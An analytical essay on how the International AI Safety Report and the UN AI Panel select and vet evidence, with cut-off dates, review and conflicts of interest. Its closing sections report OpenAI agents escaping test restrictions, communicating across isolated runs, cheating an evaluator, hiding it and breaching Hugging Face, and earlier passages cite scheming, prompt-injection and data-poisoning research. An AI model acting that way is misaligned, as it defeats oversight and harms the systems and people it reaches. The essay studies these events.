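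The argument for citing system cards is that AI companies have information others lack. DSIT's 2025 edition describes an "information gap" between what companies know about their AI systems and what governments and outside researchers know, which is especially wide before a system's general release. Companies give both commercial and safety reasons for withholding information. For some questions, they are the only source. The developments listed at the front of the 2026 Report include growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. The evidence Bengio and colleagues mention there is security analysis by AI companies, which can see how people use their products. System cards play a similar role in the evidence on biological risk.

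A company that tests its own product has an interest in the result, and outsiders often can't repeat the test. Even an honest test can mislead. According to the 2025 edition (DSIT), most existing evaluations are "spot checks" of behaviour in particular situations, and they can overestimate or underestimate a system because test conditions differ from the real world. Evaluators often need more time, and more direct access to models and training data, than companies typically provide.

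OpenAI shared early test results for o3, a model it had not yet released, after the writers had finished the same edition. In his Chair's note, Bengio judged the results important enough to warn readers that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. He also wrote that there was no public information about what o3 could do in the real world. The report would have looked out of date when it was published if it had left the results out, but including them meant that a major update depended on a company's account of a product outsiders could not yet use.

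Peer review would not have solved this, because reviewers seldom rerun experiments and can't rerun one on a model they aren't allowed to use. For example, *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the underlying code, and many scientists protested that they could not check the work. The code followed in November. During those six months, an AI researcher could have verified less of that peer-reviewed article than of an ordinary preprint with publicly released models.

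This suggests that it is more useful to distinguish claims that outsiders can check from claims they can't. Preprints and system cards both belong in the reports, but if only the developer could have produced a figure, the report should state this in the sentence that uses the figure, because readers can easily miss an asterisk a hundred pages later.

### How much proof is enough?

The question of sources reflects a larger dispute over how much evidence governments need before they act. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue against a very high bar. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but worry that demanding strong proof leads to the systematic neglect of certain risks, because some harms are hard to study and companies control much of the relevant information. They point out that the tobacco industry in the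 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation.

They propose that regulation should first aim to gather evidence. They list 15 policy goals that would help governments and researchers identify and study risks, and find that seven jurisdictions, including the EU, China and the United States, could do much more to pursue them. If they're right, a synthesis report that considered only settled findings would reward developers for withholding information.

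Other researchers think safety researchers too often claim more than they have shown. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask for evidence of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond existing technology such as search engines. They reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found the research mostly insufficient to establish marginal risk. For example, showing that a chatbot gives dangerous information is little evidence of marginal risk if the same information is in a library.

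Summerfield and colleagues (2025) make a different complaint in *Lessons from a Chimp*, which examines research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers read human traits into animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. They leave open the possibility that AI systems can scheme, but say researchers should use methods that could disprove their own claims. Much of this research reaches policymakers as preprints or system cards.

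The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and his co-authors ask when a government may act, while Kapoor, Summerfield and their colleagues ask what a study has to show. A person can believe both that weak evidence justifies a government requiring more testing and that researchers should call that evidence weak. The camps mainly disagree about what to do when nobody has been able to collect good evidence. Casper's side treats that as a reason for regulation that produces more information. Someone stricter about evidence would worry that officials will remember an alarming number from a preprint and forget its caveat.

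That worry is reasonable, but it's a better argument for careful writing than for excluding the preprint. A synthesis report can require stronger evidence for drawing a conclusion from a study than for mentioning it. In the 2026 Report's glossary, Bengio and colleagues already define some of the terms needed for this, including marginal risk and uplift study, which is a study that compares people who have access to an AI system with a baseline, such as people who have only the internet. Casper, Kapoor and Bommasani, who between them represent both sides of the dispute, all belong to the 2026 writing group.

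### arXiv's limit on reviews and position papers

On 31 October 2025, the preprint server arXiv announced that its computer science section would no longer take review articles, which survey existing research, or position papers, which argue for a view, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Authors have to supply proof of acceptance, and review at a conference workshop is generally not enough. The rule makes it harder to post these papers as preprints that an assessment could cite.

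arXiv explained that language models had made papers without new results quick and easy to write. Its computer science section was getting hundreds of review articles a month, and most were little more than annotated lists of references. It also said that such papers had never been on its official list of accepted types, and that its moderators had let good ones in at their discretion. Papers that report new research are not affected.

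The change matters here because the Safety Report uses surveys for background. The first 90 references in the 2026 Report include four arXiv preprints with "survey" in their titles, on subjects such as reasoning models and AI agents. All four appeared on arXiv before October 2025. Under the new practice, a journal or conference would have had to accept each one before it could be posted.

The delay could make a paper miss a whole edition. *Foundational Challenges*, largely a review of open problems, got into the interim report a month after Anwar and colleagues posted it. If they had needed to wait for acceptance, it would almost certainly have missed that report. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a position paper from February 2025, was also early enough to avoid the restriction.

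Researchers who write such papers now have two realistic routes. They can submit to a journal or to a conference that reviews position papers, such as the machine-learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS, and wait several months. Or they can publish through an institute or a university, which makes the paper grey literature. The Safety Report's writers cite plenty of grey literature, so they can still use a review despite arXiv's decision. But the review will be harder to find, because they and most other AI researchers would have come across it on arXiv. This will most affect researchers without a well-known institution.

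arXiv still seems to make exceptions. It hosts the 2026 Safety Report, which is itself a very long review of other people's research.

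## How writers and reviewers choose the papers

A paper that suits a section of the Safety Report and comes from an acceptable source can still go uncited because nobody on the writing team knew about it or thought it worth the space. Bengio and colleagues' description of how they made the 2026 Report is about a hundred words long. It lists who read the drafts and in what order, but doesn't explain how the writers searched the literature or chose between studies. What happens to a single paper at each step therefore mostly has to be inferred.

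### From planning to a first draft

Planning ran from February to July 2025. The Chair's two advisers for this phase were Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the interim report, and Sören Mindermann, its scientific lead. A paper's chances of being cited depend on this stage, since the planners presumably decide which subjects get a section.

The 2026 Report has three chapters and three chapter leads, so each lead probably ran one chapter, but the list of contributors doesn't show who wrote which section. Who writes a section matters because specialists start from the papers they already know, including their own and their colleagues'. Anson Ho, for example, works at Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on trends in AI, and would hardly need to search for its figures. This familiarity saves time and probably prevents mistakes, but it puts researchers at a disadvantage if none of the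 33 writers has come across their work.

The team doesn't appear to have published any record of the literature search. The writers probably worked as most researchers do in a field they know, starting from the previous edition and their own files, following citations from one paper to the next, and asking colleagues. If so, a paper can enter because a better-known paper cites it, and one that the 2025 edition cited is more likely to be cited again if its section was kept. The writers can also drop a paper because a newer study tests more recent models.

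Writers choose the first wording of each finding in the early draft. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues write that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content "in experimental settings". From that phrase, an official can learn that researchers measured the effect in studies and that it may not carry over to an election campaign. Space is also limited, so a writer with seven pages for cyberattacks and one good study for a point may well leave out the four that confirm it.

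### What reviewers can change

Outside specialists read the early drafts. The acknowledgements list 71 "informal reviewers", who may be these specialists, though Bengio and colleagues don't confirm it. The list includes the labour economist David Autor, the psychologist Sander van der Linden, who studies misinformation, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. A missing paper is probably easiest to add at this stage, because the text is still unsettled and the reader knows the subject. A specialist can also warn that a result is weaker than it looks, and the writer may then add a caveat or drop the paper. Specialists can recommend their own work too, sometimes with good reason.

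The team then combines the sections into one draft, which reveals overlaps. If two sections cite the same paper for the same purpose, one of the citations may be cut. Three groups review this draft.

The Expert Advisory Panel gives technical feedback, though its role used to be wider. In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanks it for "initially shaping the report's scope" and later commenting on the full draft. The panel's nominees are well placed to point out research from their own countries, which is useful because nearly all the writers work at institutions in Europe or North America.

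The senior advisers comment on the same draft. They have no formal power over the text, but a writer would need a good reason to ignore Geoffrey Hinton's comments on neural networks or Daron Acemoglu's on wages.

The last set of reviewers comes from 18 companies and 30 civil society organisations. Companies can correct errors in the draft's account of their system cards, but they can also press for softer wording about their products before publication. There is no sign that any company got a finding removed, but readers can't check because the reviewers' comments don't appear to be public.

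Five of the 30 civil society organisations that reviewed the text also employ someone on the writing team: the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI. These are serious research groups, and people from one institution often disagree, but their comments are a weaker outside check than those of a reviewer with no connection to the writing team.

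The writers, the chapter leads, the lead writers and the Chair then consider the feedback and "incorporate it where appropriate". This wording doesn't commit them to answering a comment or recording why they rejected it. The Report also carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the Chair or of any individual writer or adviser. An author has no named person to ask and no file to consult about why the Report left out a paper or toned down its main result.

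### Narrative and systematic reviews

The 2026 Report is in effect a narrative review, in which expert authors use their judgement to choose the studies. In a systematic review, the authors publish a search method and fixed rules for including studies, ideally before they start, and apply the rules to everything the search finds. Systematic reviews are standard in medicine, where an author who picked trials by hand could easily make a drug look better than it is.

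Suppose a writer wanted to know whether removing dangerous material from training data makes an open-weight model harder to misuse, the question *Deep Ignorance* addresses. A record of the search might look like the following. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does filtering hazardous text out of the training data make an open-weight model more resistant to harmful retraining? |
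| Where the writer looked | arXiv, the proceedings of three machine-learning conferences, and the websites of ten developers and institutes |
| Date | 1 December 2025 |
| Search terms | ("data filtering" OR "data curation") AND ("open-weight" OR "tamper-resistant") AND "language model" |
| Rules for inclusion | The study filtered training data, retrained the model on hazardous text and compared it with an unfiltered model |
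| Records found | 420, including 60 duplicates |
| Rejected on title and abstract | 325 of the remaining 360 |
| Read in full | 35 |
| Rejected after reading | 26 (11 had no retraining test, 9 had not filtered the training data, 6 had no model for comparison) |
| Included | 9 |

An author whose paper isn't among the nine could use this record to find out why. The paper may have had no comparison model, or the search terms may have missed it because its title and abstract used the phrase "corpus exclusion". Anyone who suspected the writer of citing only encouraging results could read all nine. Readers of the 2026 Report can look up every paper it cites, but they can't tell whether the writers rejected a missing paper, cut it for space or had never heard of it.

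Systematic searches have weaknesses in AI safety. Researchers haven't settled on a vocabulary, so any set of search terms will miss relevant work. Developers publish system cards on their own websites, which literature databases often don't cover. Fixed inclusion rules could also exclude the only available test of a new model because it had no comparison group. Documenting a search thoroughly also doesn't ensure that the studies it returns are good.

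The AI Risk Repository shows that the method is feasible all the same. Peter Slattery and colleagues, a team centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released it in August 2024. To find documents that classify the risks of AI, they searched databases, used software to rank about 17,000 records by likely relevance, followed citations and asked experts for suggestions. They ended up with 43 documents and extracted 777 risks from them into a public database, where users can trace each risk to its source. They sorted the risks into 23 types and found that the average document mentioned only about a third of the types. A writer who relied on one or two familiar documents could therefore have missed most of them.

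Stephen Casper, of the Safety Report's writing group, co-authored the repository, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites it. The repository's team had an easier job than the Safety Report's writers because it collected the risks that people had described, without judging how likely or serious each one was. The team could therefore include a document without deciding whether the document's claims were right.

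Systematic reviews are also slow. In a 2017 *BMJ Open* article, Borah and colleagues examined 195 medical reviews from a public register and found that they took an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication. The Safety Report comes out every year, and the 2026 edition appeared only about seven months after planning ended. That schedule makes a systematic review of every section impossible, but it leaves time for documented searches on a handful of claims. The obvious candidates are the claims that governments are most likely to act on, such as the claim that AI might help novices make biological weapons.

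### What the IPCC does differently

The IPCC's assessments aren't systematic reviews either, but outsiders can see much more of how the authors handle criticism. Anyone can register as an expert reviewer by declaring relevant expertise. For a main report, experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments then comment on a second. Each chapter has review editors, who check that the authors have dealt with the comments. Once a report is final, the IPCC posts the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change cited over 14,000 references and received over 78,000 comments.

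A climate scientist whose paper the authors overlooked can name it in a comment and later read their reason for leaving it out. An AI researcher in the same position would probably need to know one of the Safety Report's writers or work for an organisation the team consults.

As the last step, governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The scientists present can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying report, but governments can still remove material. At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, they removed charts that grouped countries by income from the summary of a report on cutting emissions. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer ministers read. Approval also makes it harder for governments to dispute the text, because their own delegates accepted it.

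| IPCC feature | What it offers | What it costs in time |
|---|---|---|
| Open registration of reviewers | Authors hear from people they don't know | Usually about eight weeks for each round, then months to work through the comments |
| Published comments and replies | Readers can see why the text changed or didn't | Little delay, since posting comes after the report is final, but authors must write the replies |
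| Line-by-line approval | Governments accept the summary's wording | One or two weeks of meetings, after a further round of written comments |

The 2021 report came out more than two years after its first expert review began. The Safety Report's team could not follow that schedule, because two eight-week review rounds alone would take up more than half of the time it had after planning, and the models under discussion would change in the meantime.

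Publishing reviewers' comments after the Safety Report comes out would not delay it, and the report has far fewer reviewers than the IPCC. The drawback is that some officials and companies might comment less frankly if they knew the public would read their remarks. The team could partly address this by removing names, but readers would then not know which requests came from companies. The IPCC's line-by-line approval is the feature least worth copying, because it would give governments a power over wording that they do not have under the Safety Report's rules.

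### How the reports record disagreement

The rules for the interim report allowed dissent to be recorded, and the report has a page headed "Differing views" between the Chair's note and the glossary. One page is too short to cover every dispute among 75 experts, and in the executive summary Bengio and his co-writers say they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

Most of the disagreement appears in the body of the text, without names. According to the interim report's summary, some experts think a slowdown in AI progress is by far the most likely outcome, while others think extremely rapid progress is possible or likely. The summary attributes the different views on severe risks to different expectations about what society will do to limit them, how well those steps will work and how fast capabilities will grow. Officials can use this explanation to see which new facts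 might settle the argument.

Attributing views to "some experts" helps papers that support a minority view. The writers can cite such a paper as evidence that the view exists, even if most of them doubt it. But readers can't tell whether "some experts" means half the field or four people.

The 2026 Report's contents list has no page for differing views. Perhaps nobody wanted an objection on record, or perhaps the team no longer offered the option. Bengio and colleagues expressed uncertainty in other ways, such as presenting more specific scenarios that drew on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters. They think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. These scenarios present the range honestly, but a finance ministry can't tell from them which case to plan for.

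The IPCC uses a fixed vocabulary to describe uncertainty. Its authors attach a level of confidence to their main findings, from "very low" to "very high", and use "likely" only for outcomes with at least a 66% probability. To assign these labels, a chapter's authors have to agree on how sure they are. The labels suit questions with a long record of measurements. A percentage for loss of control over AI would look more exact than the evidence allows, so the confidence levels are easier to borrow because they don't require a number.

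### How the UN Panel chose its evidence

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its first report in about three months. The Panel says its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the report. They answered to the Panel on content and to the university on administrative matters, an arrangement meant to protect the Panel's independence. The report also lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including the telecommunications agency and the human rights office, but does not describe what they did.

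The Panel's documents contain even less information about how papers are chosen than the Safety Report does. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI FAQ says the Panel may form working groups and consult outside experts informally, but mentions no open call for evidence or reviewers. The preliminary report doesn't identify who drafted each of its seven domains or name any outside reviewers. The members call it a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so that consultation apparently hadn't happened yet.

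The reference list suggests that no one kept a central record of which studies the Panel had considered. The 2026 Safety Report and several other works appear twice among the list's 386 entries. Four publications on AI companions, which are chatbots designed as friends or partners, appear near number 315 and again in the same order about ten places later. Most likely, different people compiled their own lists and someone joined them in a hurry. Two differently titled papers on healthcare in African languages also share one web address, so at least one of those entries must contain an error. These problems don't make the findings wrong.

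Maria Ressa, the Co-Chair, gave the main public rule about content in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), where she said that the Panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. In a group of forty people from many disciplines, that rule probably favours results already well known outside their own specialism. A new technical paper would need a member who could explain and defend it to the others. The Panel hasn't defined how many objections it takes to keep a finding out.

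The report's disclaimer reads "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues quote a stronger version, in which no member endorses every point. Their criticism still holds, because the resolution called for an account of the science and the Panel says its task includes documenting disagreements, yet the report seldom shows who disagrees or why.

Panel members differ in public. At an event in New York on 21 September 2026, Joëlle Barral, a member who works at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and said experts disagree about the extrapolation, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Marking each major claim as known or extrapolated would be a simple improvement to the next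 annual report.

Part of the problem goes back to the Panel's founding. Tony Oweke points out for the Council on Foreign Relations that the resolution set no process for deciding the Panel's working methods, because governments couldn't agree on detailed principles. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, a plenary of all member governments sets the rules for preparing reports and handling conflicts of interest. The UN Panel's members started work without such rules, although they did avoid having governments write them.

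Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish how it assesses evidence, what counts as consensus and what happens to minority positions, along with meeting summaries and its replies to expert feedback. They also ask why the report gives so much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which they say mirrors the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. They don't question those members' integrity, but argue that without a published method, readers can't distinguish a considered ranking of the risks from one that reflects the Panel's membership. The complaint is fair. Having three months to write its first report partly excuses the Panel for leaving the method out, but that excuse won't apply in May 2027.

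### Conflicts of interest

The conflict of interest that most directly affects citations is that the experts who choose the papers have usually written some of them. Excluding their work would remove some of the best research in a small field. A team can instead ask someone else to decide whether a writer's paper belongs in the text, but neither body has published a rule requiring this.

Financial interests have attracted more attention, especially at the UN. Like Barral, Panel member Girmaw Abebe Tadesse works for a large technology company. He is a principal research scientist at Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and each has promised not to take instructions from a government or anyone else. Kahl (2026) praises the UN's procedure in *One Expert,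 Many Seats*, a newsletter article critical of how Britain handles such questions. He writes that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including keeping a member out of certain decisions.

The preliminary report doesn't include the declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues compare this with the practice of three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues favour full publication for the UN Panel because the Panel warns in its own report about concentrated power in the AI industry.

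They have similar concerns about the Panel's funding. Its donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which they describe as a private fund rooted in technology wealth. The report gives no amounts or conditions. They stress that this is "not evidence of capture", and recommend pooled funding so that no donor can link its contribution to a particular publication. They disclose that one of the five, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel.

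The dispute intensified on 25 September 2026, four days after the Panel published its brief on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. No other news outlet appears to have independently confirmed the story.

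That acknowledgement has limited significance, because a conflict of interest exists when a connection could affect a person's judgement, whether or not it does. The UN could admit that such connections exist and still maintain, consistently with Kahl's account, that it had dealt with them. Nor does a shared donor show that anyone changed a finding, and the Panel's central warning about weak safeguards reflects poorly on the companies. But a critic could reply that funders may have their own reasons for emphasising extreme risks over everyday harms. Published declarations would let outsiders test both arguments, which would probably be hard to do otherwise.

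A related question is whether the Safety Report's Chair, Yoshua Bengio, has a conflict of interest. Kahl reports that in April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Bengio's institute, Mila. The first reason it gave was his role as Chair, and Mila was able to hire staff to work on the Report under him. Officials carried out the conflict-of-interest assessment that the law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish the assessment, a minister replied that the law only required confirmation that it existed.

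Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff help provide the Report's secretariat. The fund awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit he founded, for a project he leads. The government says the board has no role in choosing which projects get money, and the grant goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally. The published answer didn't cover what interests board members had declared or whether any had stepped aside.

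Kahl raises these as questions for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. The grant means that the person ultimately responsible for assessing technical safeguards also leads publicly funded work in AI safety, as many of the best-qualified candidates for the job would. It isn't evidence that the Report favours any particular research. Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, so the same interest applies to both assessments. Each body could deal with this by publishing his declaration of interests next to his name and stating who makes the decisions when the text covers his own research.

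## Deadlines and updates

Each edition of a report has a cut-off date, after which the writers no longer consider new research. They need one because a late addition changes text that reviewers have already read. A paper that comes out too late can miss the report even if the writers know it and rate it highly.

### The 2026 cut-off

Bengio and colleagues write that the 2026 Report draws on evidence "published before December 2025". That rule excludes anything published after 30 November 2025, 65 days before the Report came out on 3 February 2026. They don't define "published", but posting a preprint must count, since they cite many preprints.

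For most findings the real deadline was probably earlier. Governments' nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations had to read the consolidated draft, and the writers then had to deal with their comments. The team hasn't published the dates of these steps. To include a paper from the last week of November, a writer would probably have had to reopen a section that the reviewers had finished with. Small factual additions are easier, since a writer can add a name to a table without changing any conclusion. The Report's table of example systems, for instance, includes Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November.

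The Chair can also make an exception, as Bengio did for OpenAI's o3 in his note to the first full edition. OpenAI had announced the model on 20 December 2024, 40 days before the edition came out.

### Two papers posted two months apart

Suppose one team posts Paper A on 15 November 2025, another posts Paper B on 15 January 2026, and the writers want to cite both in a section of the Safety Report. Suppose also that the third edition comes out exactly a year after the second, with a cut-off at the end of November 2026.

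| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Posted | 15 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 |
| First edition that can cite it | 3 February 2026 | 3 February 2027 (assumed) |
| Wait | 80 days | 384 days |
| Journal acceptance, after six months of review | 15 May 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| Wait if the Report required acceptance | 445 days | 384 days |

The second team waits ten months longer because it posts two months later. The wait rises from 65 days for a paper posted on 30 November 2025 to 429 days for one posted on 1 December.

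For papers spread evenly over the year, the average wait is the gap between the cut-off and the assessment's publication plus half the interval between editions. With a gap of 65 days and an interval of 365, the average wait is about 247 days, or eight months. Moving the cut-off a month closer to publication would shorten it by a month but leave less time for review. Publishing twice a year with the same gap would shorten it by three months.

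### The IPCC counts from acceptance

The last two rows of the table apply a rule like the IPCC's. For the first part of its latest completed assessment, the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, authors could use literature that a journal had accepted by 31 January 2021. The IPCC released the report on 9 August, 190 days later. The gap between cut-off and release was 180 days for its report on the impacts of climate change and 175 days for its report on cutting emissions.

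The newest evidence in those three reports was therefore about six months old at publication, nearly three times as old as in the 2026 Safety Report. The actual difference is larger, because the IPCC's deadline is for a journal to accept a paper, not for the paper to be submitted. A paper that spent six months in review and was accepted on the last possible day had been submitted more than a year before the 2021 report came out.

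Requiring papers to be accepted before they can be cited would most harm those from the last few months before each cut-off. Paper A would miss the 2026 edition and wait more than a year, while Paper B would be unaffected because its review would end well before the next cut-off. But readers would know that every cited paper had passed some outside check.

Climate scientists can work under such a rule, even though the previous IPCC report on the physical science had come out in 2013, because the atmosphere responds to carbon dioxide much as it did then. The rule is a bigger problem for AI safety research because developers may replace a model within months.

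### Why the team added Key Updates

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explain the decision to publish between editions. When the first full edition came out in January 2025, reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were new and their implications uncertain. By October, millions of people used them every day. The writers worry that people get used to each advance so quickly that they lose track of how fast AI is advancing. One of their examples is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields. The best systems answered about 5% correctly at the start of 2025 and about 25% by October.

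The first Key Update, which the UK government published that month, covers advances in capabilities and what they mean for biological risk, cybersecurity, jobs and the oversight of AI systems. It includes reports of models that recognised a test and misled the people running it, with the caveat that this evidence comes mainly from laboratories. In the November update, on safeguards and risk management, Bengio reports that attackers who hide instructions in a model's input still succeed about half the time if they get ten attempts. The update also reports that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can plant unwanted behaviour.

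The updates sharply shortened the wait for papers on these subjects. The October update includes test results from August 2025. A paper posted in mid-August would have waited 172 days for the February Report but about two months for that update. The November update discusses removing harmful material from training data, three months after the *Deep Ignorance* preprint on that subject appeared.

Papers on subjects the updates didn't cover still had to wait for the full Report in February. Bengio left society's ability to withstand harm for that Report, so a study of how hospitals recover from AI-assisted attacks would have had to wait. Inclusion in an update probably also improved a paper's chances of getting into the 2026 Report. The same two lead writers produced the updates and the Report, and several findings recur in both, so a paper in an update had presumably already met most of the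 Report's criteria.

It isn't clear whether the Key Updates will continue. In AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio said the aim was to give decision-makers timely updates "in advance of the second International AI Safety Report", which suggests the updates were meant to fill the gap between two editions and not necessarily to become a permanent series. As of early October 2026, the team did not appear to have issued an update that year or announced a date for the third edition. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports that Bengio pledged continued support for independent assessments at the India summit in February, but that pledge doesn't establish when the next edition will appear. Both full editions came out shortly before a summit, so the date of the next summit may be a better guide to the third edition's timing than the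 anniversary of the second.

Paper B would have waited 273 days instead of 384 if an update on its subject had been published in mid-October 2026. Without one, it has to wait for the third edition, which could be late.

The UN Panel has firmer plans. Besides its comprehensive report for May 2027, it intends to keep updating the preliminary report through the year and issue thematic briefs "addressing developments as they arise", according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The first brief took about two months.

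### From a breach to a UN brief in 67 days

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its infrastructure. According to Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, OpenAI said a few days later that its own models were responsible and that it had been testing their hacking ability with some of their usual refusals reduced. The timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* dates this statement to 21 July.

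OpenAI saw models escaping their restricted test environment in late May and let the evaluation run, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an independent investigation the same day. The UN Panel's brief followed on 21 September.

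| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Hugging Face's notice |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports the intrusion | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirms that its agents were responsible | 5 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 41 |
| 21 September | The UN Panel publishes its brief | 67 |

An international body assessed the two August reports after 26 days. If the assessment had depended on a third edition of the Safety Report on 3 February 2027, it would have come after 161 days.

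According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the members relied on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. The accounts of the incident itself are all grey literature, because no journal could have reviewed and published one in nine weeks. METR judged independently, but the agents ran on OpenAI's systems, so its investigators presumably depended on records that OpenAI let them see.

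According to the Panel, between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also gained access to parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. The members call this one of the clearest real-world warnings so far that people could lose control of AI through misalignment, where capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intend.

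In passages of its brief that appear in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the Panel argues that greater capability can make matters worse when a system's actions consistently serve an unwanted goal, because the system gets better at pursuing that goal. By contrast, a system that gives wrong answers because it lacks knowledge usually improves as it becomes more capable. The Panel also found that several layers of protection failed at once, including monitoring and response.

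The members review how fields such as aviation and nuclear power manage dangerous systems. They argue that failures can cross borders and that no single country or company sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. They do not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and they make no recommendations.

The brief changes how the 2026 Safety Report reads. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "lack the capabilities" to pose loss-of-control risks, meaning scenarios where AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, defines loss of control more broadly, as any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People did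 stop the activity in July, so the breach doesn't contradict the February sentence under the Report's narrower definition. But an official who relied on that sentence in August would have underestimated the risk. Within months, newer data had also overtaken the Report's figure for the length of programming task that AI agents can complete.

### What happens to checking

The team had less outside help with the Key Updates than with the full Report. Governments' nominees gave technical feedback on both updates, and the updates name 23 senior advisers. But the acknowledgements list only five outside commenters for the first update and three for the second, compared with 71 informal reviewers for the 2026 Report. A shorter text needs fewer readers, and the full Report is 220 pages long, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

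Still, mistakes got through. In the second update, the caption to a chart of attack success rates gives the period covered as April 2024 to July 2025, but the chart includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The error doesn't affect the finding, but another careful reader might have caught it.

The UN brief shows similar signs of haste. The Panel's web page gives it two slightly different titles, and the press release repeats a sentence within a quotation. The brief is labelled "advance unedited version", the UN's term for documents that its editors have not yet worked on. The label does not indicate how thoroughly the Panel's members checked the science.

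The diplomatic calendar may explain some of the hurry. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly's busiest week. On the same day, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The declaration is poor evidence of the Panel's influence, because the countries' diplomats had presumably settled most of the wording before they could read the brief.

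It is harder to say whether 26 days were enough to interpret the August reports, because people disagreed about what the breach meant. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that there was no "rogue" agent, because the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, which was to get past restrictions and hack into servers. He thought the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. Hendrix reports that many observers likewise saw OpenAI's talk of an unprecedented incident as an attempt to shift the blame from its executives and engineers to its AI. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, objected that a podcaster's popular account of the agents as successive "AI civilisations" was anthropomorphic.

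Newport wrote before the August reports, which weaken the first half of his argument. A system built to hack can be expected to hack, but the exercise did not involve trying to hide cheating from an evaluator. METR also judged that the attack was aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring worked. The second half of his argument holds up well, since OpenAI had seen escapes in May and carried on, and the Panel accepts much of it. The Panel's press release describes neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but the Panel is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to "adopt goals of their own" and conceal what they do.

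That more serious concern needs the most checking. More time might not have much improved the account of what happened in July, because outsiders can't examine OpenAI's logs unless the company lets them. But with more time, specialists could have reviewed a draft and challenged the generalization from one incident to training methods. That generalization depends on other research, and on how much a test with reduced refusals can reveal about products with their usual safeguards. The Panel did separate what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents, so readers can at least see where the extrapolation begins.

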